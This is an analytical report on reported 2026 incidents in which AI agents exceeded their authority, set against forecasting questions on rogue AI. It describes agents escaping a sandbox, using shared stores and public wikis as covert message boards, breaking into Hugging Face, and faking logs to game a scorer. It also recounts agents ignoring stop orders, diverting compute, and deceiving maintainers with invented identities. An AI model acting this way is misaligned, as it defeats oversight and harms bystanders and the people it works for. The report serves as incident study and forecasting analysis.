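Some of the smaller events have already happened. In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, opened non-public files on a government website and published an attack on a stranger, without anyone telling them to. The best-documented case is the July break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The company, the AI's developer and an outside investigator have published accounts of it.

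### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. The other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not intend to release. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to obtain secret text, called a flag, that proves it got in. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions made clear that an agent should use only the specified flaw and would fail if it used another approach.

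OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and automatic reviews that OpenAI uses in its products. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no direct internet access. But the agents shared an internal store of software packages, and they found ways to use it to leave each other messages and reach the internet.

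The runs began on 7 July, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents over the next few days. By 13 July, about 1,200 of them had sent over 70,000 messages and files through the shared store. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. The next day, agents extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers and then ran their own commands there. About 700 agents joined the attack. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

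OpenAI's technical report gives the fullest list of what the AI systems accessed. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's users. They collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and messaging system, downloaded four private code repositories and copied private data. They also stored files in someone's account at another company and took over a customer's workspace at the cloud provider Modal.

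Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. The main harms were the loss of private data and secrets, and the work of replacing credentials and rebuilding machines.

### Nine days to find the developer

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, through monitoring software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July. The attack had largely died down by then, because many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR thinks an outside process probably shut them down, but doesn't know what it was.

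On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent system had attacked it. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know which model the attacker had used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity in its own research systems, where agents had also gained administrator access. While investigating this activity, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. Connecting the agents with their developer had taken nine days from the first intrusion.

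On 21 July, OpenAI made public its role in the breach of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July, and by 23 July it had reported that all work involving that family of research models was shut down. It then found another version from the same family, which it shut down on 29 July. A developer can therefore regain control of the main system and still need more than a week to find all the versions it is running.

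### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI attributes the attack largely to reward hacking, and METR's findings support this. Agents that couldn't pass a task by the intended method kept looking for another one. Some ExploitGym tasks appear to be impossible, because the specified flaw gives no way to reach the flag. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board.

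The two accounts differ on what the agents hoped to find. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to the tasks. METR concluded that most wanted to know how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. METR had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned getting access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent, and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR had no time to check the labels carefully and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

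The attack was also unnecessary. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They held back these flags because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed a second check would examine how they had obtained them. OpenAI did not run that check, so according to METR the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags.

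Some of the behaviour looks more like power-seeking. Of the 100 agents, 66 expressed a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials. Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from a risky experiment, which is hard to explain if each was pursuing only its own score. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate when given a tool for doing so, and it thinks this habit carried over to the message board.

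The agents understood that they did not have permission. In the transcripts that METR checked for this, they often wrote that their actions were outside the task, and METR found no agent that thought the attack was part of it. One agent reasoned that the task was impossible and its peers were already attacking, so it should continue. Another decided that the activity was malicious and did not take part.

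A search of about 1,300 transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand took part in the attack.

The agents avoided some actions. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first dropped it. A third, on ethical grounds, avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, although it kept using stolen credentials. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

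The agents did try to deceive the scorer. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked records of the commands an agent had run, though all the examples METR found involved small tests. METR found only weak signs that the agents tried to deceive people, so the case looks much more like reward hacking than scheming.

METR's conclusions come with unusual limitations. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to read most of the material. METR could not rule out that the model had misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says it mentioned every important removal. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

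### Two months of warnings

Agents had been getting round OpenAI's restrictions since May. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files it could not reach, so it tried to break through the package store to get them. On 12 May, another agent left a note in the package store asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet. Around then, an OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden access.

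On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package store as a message board, but on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. The agents' traffic crashed the store on 4 July, and the next day responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI replaced the store, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents regained internet access just after midnight.

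Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand how much it mattered.

Training had also rewarded some of this behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score. OpenAI's later review found that agents probed systems outside their tasks increasingly often during one of the training runs behind the research model. In theory, this is how reward hacking develops, and here the process produced a model that later broke into another company.

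After the incident, OpenAI tested whether the safeguards in its products would have made a difference. In preliminary experiments, adding the usual instructions and software cut the tendency to break into out-of-scope systems by a factor of over 100. An automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These results suggest that customers' agents are much less likely to behave this way, but OpenAI was testing its own safeguards. The safeguards also don't help when a company turns them off to run a test.

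### Other tests that affected real systems

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured hacking tests dating back to April. Anadolu names the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Mythos 5 also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. If an agent mistook a real company for part of the exercise, it may have been following its instructions as it understood them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had much less reason to make that mistake.

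OpenAI's models also took part in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test, with open internet access and no cyber-safety filters. OpenAI says the institute wanted them to find their own tools, as a real attacker would. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. If each came from a different run, about 16 per cent of the runs included one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 10 to 23 per cent if the runs were independent. This test is weak evidence about ordinary agents, as are other hacking tests with the safeguards off.

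An OpenAI agent bypassed controls on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. There was no sign that it had reached patient records, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026).

*How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) lists this among the incidents that happened during training or evaluation, with others including access to a research organisation's non-public data and a change to a third party's database. The database change is potentially more serious than reading a file, because other people may rely on the altered data before anyone notices.

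OpenAI's agents also used a German wiki as a message board. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not disclose this for weeks. The company said it had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident because it affected the security of OpenAI and others. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that it treated the wiki case as misalignment similar to behaviour it had already disclosed. OpenAI added that its practices for disclosing misalignment needed to expand.

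Two days after her first story, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that independent researchers had found more sites where the agents seemed to have acted without permission. PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* says that six sets of investigators found such sites, some of them obscure wikis two decades old. The agents were cheating on a test and broke its restrictions on posting to the web, though their behaviour did not amount to hacking. Outsiders, not OpenAI, revealed how far the activity had spread.

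### Three cases from early 2026

The AI safety researcher David Krueger lists three earlier cases unrelated to hacking tests. In one, an agent submitted code to Matplotlib, a free library for drawing graphs. When Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him. Shambaugh then described the incident publicly. The post harmed his reputation, and readers could not tell at first whether the agent's owner had asked for it.

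In another case, Summer Yue, an alignment researcher at Meta, told an agent to suggest which of her emails to delete and to wait for her approval. It started deleting them anyway and carried on after she messaged it to stop, so she had to run to the computer it was working on to stop it. The case is unusually clear because Yue was both the victim and the person who gave the instruction, so she could say exactly what she had allowed.

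The remaining case happened during training. Security alerts led researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba to discover that an agent had diverted some of their computing power to mine cryptocurrency, which its task did not require. The direct harm was the loss of that computing power, but an agent that can turn spare computing power into money has one of the abilities it would need to keep running outside its developer's systems.

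### Attacks with an unclear or hostile operator

Reports from the autumn and winter of 2026 include several break-ins by AI agents that may have been following instructions. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis disclosed on 30 October that an outsider had used "offensive agentic techniques" to enter its internal systems. The attacker accessed some customers' names and email addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainalysis Warns Customers After "Offensive Agentic" Security Incident*. From the published facts, this looks like a person misusing AI.

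Other cases are harder to classify:

- Spain's data protection agency was investigating a reported breach in which an agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a weakness and reached personal data (Townsend (2026), in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*).
- Agents reportedly entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*).
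- The AI company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent that was looking for cloud credentials, while related attacks obtained such credentials at two other companies (The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026)).

Each case could be a crime, an authorised security test or an agent exceeding its instructions. Which it is depends on who launched the agents and what that person asked for. Victims usually can't see either, as Hugging Face found in July. In its first disclosure, it assumed that the attacker was using either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open one, but the activity came from a developer's own test.

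### Gaps in the public record

The security company Manifold Security, which is separate from the forecasting platform Manifold, keeps a list of incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. By 30 October 2026, the list contained 59 public cases from July 2025 to September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that only 24 per cent of them came with a full account of the root cause and 12 per cent with the exact model and version.

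The median time from first action to disclosure was 70 days, so any such list is likely to be missing recent incidents. If the same delay applied to all incidents that eventually become public, about half of those that began on 21 August would still have been unknown on 30 October. The true delay may be longer, because the list can't include incidents that nobody has disclosed yet.

We also rarely know how many runs went well. Suppose people give agents n tasks, a fraction p of the tasks lead to a harmful unauthorised action, and a fraction d of those actions become public. The expected number of public incidents is then

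n × p × d.

A list of 59 incidents could reflect very different risks per task. To use invented figures, it could come from 118 million tasks if agents took one unauthorised action per million tasks and half of those actions were made public. It could also come from 5.9 million tasks if agents took one per thousand and 1 per cent were made public, in which case the risk per task would be 1,000 times higher. The number of reported incidents could also rise because agents are behaving worse, because people are using them more, or because companies are disclosing more.

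Even the Hugging Face case doesn't give forecasters a simple rate of unauthorised action. About 700 out of tens of thousands of agents took part, which is at most a few per cent, but they were copies of two models, they influenced each other, and many had impossible tasks. The case is therefore closer to one incident than to 700 independent ones.

Most of the detailed evidence comes from tests, where developers record everything an agent does. Ordinary users keep fewer records and may miss a small unauthorised action or blame it on a software fault, so tests are probably overrepresented. Tests also tend to involve hacking, which makes a break-in more likely than when an agent is answering customers' emails.

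The developers also control much of the information. US congressman Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI that it still had not said how many times its models had gained unauthorised internet access from training or test environments. According to his letter, OpenAI had acknowledged earlier activity in May and June but declined to describe or count it. OpenAI has since described some of these episodes in its technical report, without giving a total.

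First accounts of an incident can also change. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later added that four accounts on outside services had seen limited use, and said that its next model, Astra, was not involved. According to OpenAI's technical report, one of the models that attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July came from the same family as Astra but had different later training.

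METR has proposed a fuller investigation that, according to The Decoder, would also examine whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second question matters especially for forecasts of serious harm, because an incident doesn't show how far an agent would have gone with more opportunity.

### The incidents compared

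A dash marks a point that the accounts above do not settle.

| Incident | Instruction | Setting | Unauthorised action | Harm | How it came to light | Control regained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Get a flag by exploiting a specified flaw | OpenAI hacking test, classifiers off | Left the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face | Stolen credentials and private data; repair work | Hugging Face's monitoring; OpenAI made the link later | Yes; last known related model version shut down 29 July |
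| Anthropic's models, from April 2026 | Hacking tasks | Misconfigured tests | Broke into three organisations | Malicious package ran on 15 systems | Anthropic disclosed it | – |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | Hacking exercises | Test with internet on, classifiers off | 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs | – | The testers reported it | – |
| Medicare portal, 2026 | – | Training or evaluation | Bypassed controls and opened non-public files | No patient records found | – | – |
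| German wiki and other sites, 2026 | Complete a test without posting on the web | OpenAI test | Exchanged messages on public websites | Misuse of other people's sites | Partly through outside researchers | – |
| Matplotlib, early 2026 | – | Ordinary use | Published an attack on a maintainer | Damage to his reputation | The victim described it | – |
| Deleted emails, early 2026 | Suggest deletions and wait for approval | Ordinary use | Deleted emails and ignored orders to stop | Lost emails | The user saw it happen | Yes, by hand |
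| Cryptocurrency mining, early 2026 | A training task that did not involve mining | Training | Diverted computing power | Cost of the computing power | Security alerts | – |

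## Would the incidents of 2026 settle the questions already asked?

The break-in at Hugging Face would probably settle the loosest of the existing questions as yes, but it is far from enough for those that require deaths or huge losses. The answers to several others depend on the meaning of a single word, such as "independently" or "disable", that seemed clear until there was a real case to apply it to.

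### Did the agents act independently?

Question 16014 asks whether anyone will report, before 2033, that an AI system "independently" gained unauthorised access to another computer system. The intrusion at Hugging Face clearly meets most of these conditions, because the company had not let the agents in, and both it and OpenAI reported what happened. Whether the agents acted independently is less clear, because OpenAI had told them to hack something. Christopher Whyte, a cybersecurity expert at Virginia Commonwealth University, said in a VCU article that the significance of the incident partly depends on whether a model really hacked a company "on its own".

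Writers have used the word both ways. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* treats the incident as a case of AIs independently taking offensive action. According to GovTech, a news site about technology in government, the AI independently figured out how to exploit a series of flaws. GovTech's use describes only the method, and would also be true of an agent that a criminal had told to attack a bank.

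The background text on Manifold defines "independently" as "without human guidance". The agents had guidance, but it directed them to a particular flaw in a particular program, and nobody directed them to Hugging Face. The text also says the most interesting actions are ones that an AI's creators might not have predicted and people typically see as morally wrong. Breaking into a bystander's servers to cheat on a test fits both descriptions, so "yes" seems the better answer.

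A resolver who still had doubts could turn to other cases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that Anthropic found the three break-ins by Claude when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. These cases are weaker because Claude may have mistaken the targets for part of the exercise. According to CNN's Matt Egan in *Godfather of AI*, Meta also disclosed in August that one of its agents had hacked another organisation. To keep the question open, a resolver would need a reason to reject every one of these cases.

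The Metaculus question about access "outside its designated environment" is easier still to settle, because the agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox and didn't. In November 2025, forecasters gave about a 25 per cent chance of this happening before 8 April 2027. The break-in came nine months before that date. The forecasters seem to have expected it later than it came, though there were only 16 of them and this is only one outcome.

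### Had anyone trained the models to escape?

Manifold's "rogue AI" market excludes, for example, a model that a student deliberately trained to break out of sandboxes. That exclusion doesn't seem to apply to the attack. OpenAI had trained its research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, but there is no evidence that it deliberately trained the model to escape. The closest thing is the exercise in which OpenAI mistakenly rewarded an agent for copying a hidden software library. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, was a commercial product.

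A better argument for betting no would be Manifold's reason for the exclusion, which is that the market concerns AIs that spontaneously develop harmful goals. The agents were trying to pass a test and harmed Hugging Face only as a means of doing so. But one of the market's own examples, a chatbot whose output lets it run commands on the servers that host it, doesn't require a harmful goal.

OpenAI's agents came close to that example when they broke into OpenAI's own research systems. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* dates this to between 13 and 19 July, after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. This break-in may be a better reason to resolve the market yes than the more famous attack. The evidence is thinner, though, because the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did not cover it, so the public largely has to rely on OpenAI's account.

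### Did OpenAI disable the system?

An incident meets the criteria of the Forecasting Research Institute's question only if developers try to "disable or destroy" their own AI system after it has sought power. Hacking counts as power-seeking, and a model at this level almost certainly cost more than the required $5 million.

The agents stopped in stages, and only some of these stages count. Some agents stopped on 12 July for unexplained reasons. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not yet know about the hacking, so even if some process at OpenAI stopped them, it can't have been a response to the attack. The rest stopped when Hugging Face locked them out, but Hugging Face was not their developer.

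Stopping a test run ends only one use of a model, and the developer can start the same model again. OpenAI's later shutdown of all work involving that family of research models seems much closer to disabling a system, although OpenAI may have kept the weights. The shutdown did not disable GPT-5.6 Sol, since METR used that model in August to read the transcripts of the attack.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* sets out a plan for continuing to build such models more safely, through stronger protection for the company's research network, monitoring of models' written reasoning and changes to training. But the question on Manifold requires only an attempt to disable one system, and it doesn't say for how long. A yes would be defensible, though some of the experts who found the question informative may have imagined something more permanent.

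### Deaths, dollars and copies

Nobody died in the break-in. Neither company seems to have published a figure for its cost, but it is very unlikely to be near $1 billion, the threshold in the Metaculus malfunction question and the similar one on Manifold. If 200 engineers had spent a month on repairs at $30,000 each, the bill would be $6 million, or 0.6 per cent of that threshold. Stolen data could lead to further losses, but they would have to be very large to reach $1 billion.

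Even if the attack had caused a billion dollars in damage, it might not have counted on Metaculus, because the malfunction question excludes human negligence. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Stephen Casper of Harvard said the test did not appear to be particularly well sandboxed or monitored. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, called letting the agent get so far "probably slightly reckless in some ways". A strict resolver could cite either remark as grounds for resolving the question as no.

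The requirement that the AI behave "unexpectedly" also becomes harder to meet with every incident. OpenAI could say in July that it had not expected its agents to attack another company, but that claim would be much less convincing after a second attack of the same kind. The same goes for the rule about ignored risks in Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause*. Questions like these become harder to resolve yes as evidence of the danger accumulates, which is presumably the opposite of what their writers wanted.

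Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* has a lower threshold of $100 million in damage during 2026. Its definition of loss of control covers an AI that operates in ways its developers did not intend, so the break-in meets the definition but not the damage threshold. The market stood at 25 per cent in May, two months before the attack.

A less obvious candidate is Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?*, which requires an agent to damage a company worth over $10 billion after being activated by that company's own insiders. The damage to Hugging Face can't count, because people at OpenAI activated those agents. But the agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems, which OpenAI then had to investigate and repair, and that damage might count. It is debatable whether it was "serious damage" for such a large company.

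The break-in doesn't settle the question about self-replication either. The agents ran commands on Hugging Face's machines, but the models issuing those commands apparently kept running on computers that OpenAI controlled. To copy themselves, the models would have needed their weights. In September, the 14 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July* gave a 7 per cent chance that anyone would confirm before 2027 that the agents had taken any of OpenAI's weights.

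### The Medicare portal and the UK tests

The agent that opened non-public files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal got past access controls on somebody else's system. That is enough for question 16014, unless a person told the agent to do it. It is probably not enough for the more carefully worded market on restricted systems, because a health statistics portal is not really a high-risk system if no patient records were at risk.

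That market also requires a "deployed" AI, meaning one used in the real world and not just in a laboratory demonstration. The Medicare agent was in training or evaluation, but the website was real. The Manifold rules exclude tests on simulated systems but don't clearly cover an agent that reaches a real system during a test. The Hugging Face case has the same problem, and it is also debatable whether a host for AI models is a high-risk system. Under the rules, the resolver should lean towards no when a case is very ambiguous.

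The UK AI Security Institute's runs show the opposite pattern, with doubtful access but clear attempted harm. In the worst case, quoted from the institute's report in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, invented several identities and used them to persuade one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent real people messages, some of which contained malicious code.

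This would meet the criteria of the "rogue AI" market better than the Hugging Face break-in does, because attempted harm is enough and planting malicious code is hard to describe as anything less. It would not clearly settle question 16014, since trying to get code approved is not the same as gaining access to a computer. It is also unclear whether the agent left its "designated environment", because the institute had deliberately given it internet access. The scam question on Manifold requires a victim to lose $500 and excludes safety tests.

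In the table, "arguable" means that two careful resolvers could reach different answers from the same published facts.

| Question | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | UK tests, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access (16014) | Yes: nobody chose that target for the agents | Yes: it bypassed access controls | Arguable: attempted code insertion may not be "access" |
| Access outside the designated environment | Yes: the agents left the sandbox | Yes: the files were non-public | Arguable: the testers had opened the internet |
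| Restricted high-risk systems | Arguable: "deployed" and "high-risk" | No: statistics files are not high-risk | No: the project was public |
| "Rogue AI" incident | Yes: the exclusion for deliberate training does not apply | Arguable: "significant harm" | Yes: an attempt is enough |
| Shutdown after power-seeking | Arguable: "disable" | Arguable: depends what OpenAI did with the model | No: the testers were not the developer |
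| Scam of at least $500 | No: no swindle | No: no swindle | No: no loss, and a safety test |
| Copies on 50 devices | No: no known copy of a model | No: no known copy | No: no known copy |
| Loss of control costing over $100 million | No: damage too small | No: damage too small | No: damage too small |
| Company damaged by its own agent | Arguable: "serious damage" to OpenAI | No: the portal was not OpenAI's | No: outsiders were the targets |
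| 100 deaths or $1 billion | No: damage too small | No: damage too small | No: damage too small |

### What the platforms have decided

There is no public sign that Metaculus or Manifold has resolved any of these questions because of the 2026 incidents. The latest probabilities found for most of them date from before July, so some may have changed since, and some questions may have closed. There is also no public sign that traders have discussed whether the Hugging Face agents were "independent".

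The resolutions that turned up are older. The short version of the access question on Metaculus resolved no at the start of 2025. So did Manifold's *Will AI spread through malware before 2025?*, which required a chain of three computers, with AI software on each installing AI software on the next against its owner's will. The Hugging Face attack would not have met that condition even if it had happened in time, because the agents sent commands to the servers and did not install themselves there.

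Traders argued about wording in Manifold's *The first real AI safety incident will occur*, a market based on the Forbes writer Rob Toews's prediction for 2025. The market's creator promised to follow Toews's own verdict on the prediction, even if everyone else disagreed. One trader complained that many of Toews's earlier verdicts were questionable, and said they would bet the price down from 40 to 20 per cent if the criteria were stricter. Someone also commented that a self-driving Tesla hitting a truck could count as an AI safety incident, in which case the first one had already happened.

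The price of that market therefore combined a forecast about AI with a forecast about Toews. The price of any question with an arguable clause similarly depends on the resolver's judgement as well as on the event. If a trader is certain that the event has happened but gives the resolver only a 70 per cent chance of agreeing, the trader's fair price is 0.70.

### Is "rogue" the right word?

People who agree on what the agents did disagree about whether to call it rogue. Woodward told Scientific American that the agent had "not gone rogue", because it did what OpenAI asked and cheated to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, called it "definitely rogue" in the sense that a plain instruction to solve a task turned into something clearly unintended. The instructions support Hobbhahn's view, since they limited the agents to one specified flaw.

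In *Rogue AI is already here*, the AI safety researcher David Krueger (2026) had declared the matter settled in March, four months before the break-in. He cited the attack on the Matplotlib maintainer, the deleted emails and the cryptocurrency mining, which all happened within about three weeks. The emails alone support his headline, because Summer Yue had forbidden what her agent did. The summer's incidents made his case much stronger.

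They give less support to the rest of Krueger's article, which describes the events as AIs turning against humans and calls for a global shutdown of advanced AI development. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to fool a scoring program, and some of them declined to damage the machines they had broken into. Three cases in three weeks are also weak evidence of a trend when nobody knows how many agents were running. His conclusion about policy might still be right, but these cases don't establish it, so it needs the arguments about what more capable systems would do.

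Techdirt considers "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines but obscures important issues, such as the human failure to contain the agents. A headline about a rogue agent leaves out the two months of warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

But failures of containment explain only how the agents could get out, not why they did things their instructions ruled out, often while recognising this in their written reasoning. In the UK tests, the internet was deliberately left open, and an agent still invented people to deceive a volunteer. Techdirt itself reports that the agents on the German wiki impersonated an administrator, using an account name with a Cyrillic letter in place of a nearly identical Latin one. It is difficult to describe this accurately without a verb we normally use for people.

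In *Is AI becoming feral?*, the Oxford authors Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez propose a different word, "feral", which they define as once tame but now out of control and worse than wild, like the goats that people brought to islands and that then destroyed the vegetation. They apply the word to whole technologies as well as single systems. In their account, printing went feral during the Reformation, when cheap pamphlets had consequences that nobody could contain, and the state later tamed it by commissioning an official English Bible.

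Ravetz and colleagues warn that a hurried patch may simply move the behaviour somewhere less visible, which fits the facts well. After OpenAI patched its systems in early July, agents were back on the internet within hours of the restart. The comparison with feral goats fits less well, because feral goats feed themselves and breed, while these agents ran on their developer's computers and stopped when it shut them down. "Feral" would suit a population of self-supporting copies much better, but nobody has found one. The word would also be very hard to use in a forecasting question, because a technology doesn't become feral on a particular day.

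The computer scientist Ben Goertzel told Egan that the models were amoral and were "just trying to complete their goals", which is consistent with the evidence for reward hacking. He also said that they didn't know they were cheating, but the transcripts contradict this. According to 80,000 Hours, coordinating agents assigned others to tamper with their own activity logs to cover their tracks. Whether or not a language model "knows" anything, the rule was in the models' reasoning when they broke it.

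The Institute for Security and Technology lists goal misgeneralisation among the signs it saw in the case. The high score for copying the hidden library suggests that training had rewarded this kind of shortcut directly, so reward hacking seems the better diagnosis. The questions above would resolve the same way under either diagnosis.

### A label that a machine wrote

An official database does not necessarily avoid these arguments. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports about AI and classifies the events they describe. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* classes the break-in as an "AI incident" because the system's "malfunction or misuse" directly caused harm. That phrase covers both possibilities, so it doesn't establish whether somebody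 wanted the attack, which is what most forecasters want to know. The explanation is also tagged "AI generated", and a notice says that the information should not be reported as the official view of the OECD or its members.

The monitor has a second entry for the same event, OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026). It dates the attack to 22 July, which was the day after OpenAI admitted its role and more than a week after the attack had ended. A resolver who counted entries would count the break-in twice, with only one of the entries calling it "rogue".

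The market on restricted systems requires a government body or international organisation to describe an event as a serious or major security breach, and the second entry calls the break-in the "first major AI safety breach". A hasty resolver might accept this as the OECD's judgement, although a program wrote it and the OECD disclaims it. Manifold's market on loss of control lists incident databases among its sources, and its own description is also AI-generated. If it were resolved using an entry like this, both the rules and the evidence would be AI-generated.

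The threshold can also shift between entries. In August, OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) treated unauthorised access and attempted harm as enough for an "incident", even where the attacks had done no damage. That rule is sensible for a database meant to catch problems early, but it makes "incident" a poor measure of harm.

### Why a yes can miss what the author feared

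Almost all the doubt came from clauses about the relationship between a person and a machine. "Independently" depends on what the person had asked for, "deployed" on why the system was running, and "disable" on what the developer meant to do next. The thresholds for deaths and money were easy to apply only because the damage was so far below them. If the loss had been around $1 billion, people would have disagreed about what to count.

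People who worry about an AI with dangerous aims of its own can't observe those aims, so they ask about something such an AI would do, like breaking into a computer. The background to question 16014 mentions extinction and the development of "goal-oriented independent thought" in AI. In July, agents that were cheating on a test did what the question describes. The question can therefore resolve yes on its ordinary meaning without providing much evidence about the danger that prompted it.

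The prices put a limit on how much we could learn. Let C be a catastrophe that somebody fears, and let Y be the event that a question resolves yes. By Bayes' theorem,

P(C | Y) = P(Y | C) × P(C) / P(Y) ≤ P(C) / P(Y),

because P(Y | C) can't be more than 1. If P(Y) was 88 per cent, as it was for question 16014 in April 2025, a yes can multiply the probability of any catastrophe by at most 1/0.88, or about 1.14. Someone who had put the risk at 5 per cent could move to 5.7 per cent at most. For the shutdown question, at 66 per cent, the most they could move to is 7.6 per cent.

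This limit applies only to the "yes" answer itself. The date can justify a larger change in someone's view of the risk, because a break-in in 2026 is more surprising than one at some point before 2033. So can the details of how the agents behaved, which are far more informative than the answer alone.

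## How likely do forecasters think it is?

Several panels and surveys have asked about serious harm directly, instead of using a break-in as a stand-in for it. Their estimates for the years around 2031 range from far below 0.01 per cent to about 80 per cent, mostly because they concern very different events. Few of them distinguish a rogue AI from one that makes a mistake or follows a criminal's instructions. All the estimates predate the break-in at Hugging Face, so some of the forecasters may have changed their minds since.

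### Fifty deaths or $100 billion

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which introduced the project, lists computer scientists, economists and technologists among the experts. In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median forecasts of 62 per cent for experts, 70 per cent for superforecasters and 35 per cent for the public.

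The institute also asked about timing. If such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters see a one-in-four chance that it will come by 2031, and an even chance that it will come by 2035. The experts' probability of an event by 2031 is therefore roughly

0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 16 per cent.

The same calculation gives about 18 per cent for the superforecasters. The experts' figure, spread evenly over five years, is a risk of about 3 per cent a year.

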